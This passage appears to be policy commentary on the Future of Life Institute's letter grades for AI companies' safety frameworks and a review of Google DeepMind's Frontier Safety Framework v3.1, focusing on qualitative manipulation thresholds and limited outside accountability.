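The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade the companies. For safety frameworks, they gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C-, xAI a D and Mistral an F. These grades cover whole frameworks, so they do not measure how well a company handles manipulation or theft. OpenAI's grade is based on its Preparedness Framework because the Institute did not include the newer compliance document. Mistral got an F because it had no public framework, and the grade can't account for anything the company may have given the AI Office.

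The reviewers' more relevant criticism is that many thresholds are qualitative. The Institute recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make theirs measurable. It praises Google for adding manipulation to its framework but treats the manipulation threshold as qualitative, like the others.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a separate review, found that the April 2026 update improved the framework overall, but that its governance section was thin and it still relied on Google's internal judgement, with little outside accountability. This reliance matters more for manipulation than for hacking. An outside tester can often check whether a model broke into a network, but only Google can decide whether a model has reached a threshold that depends on undefined terms such as "substantially"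 and "severe".
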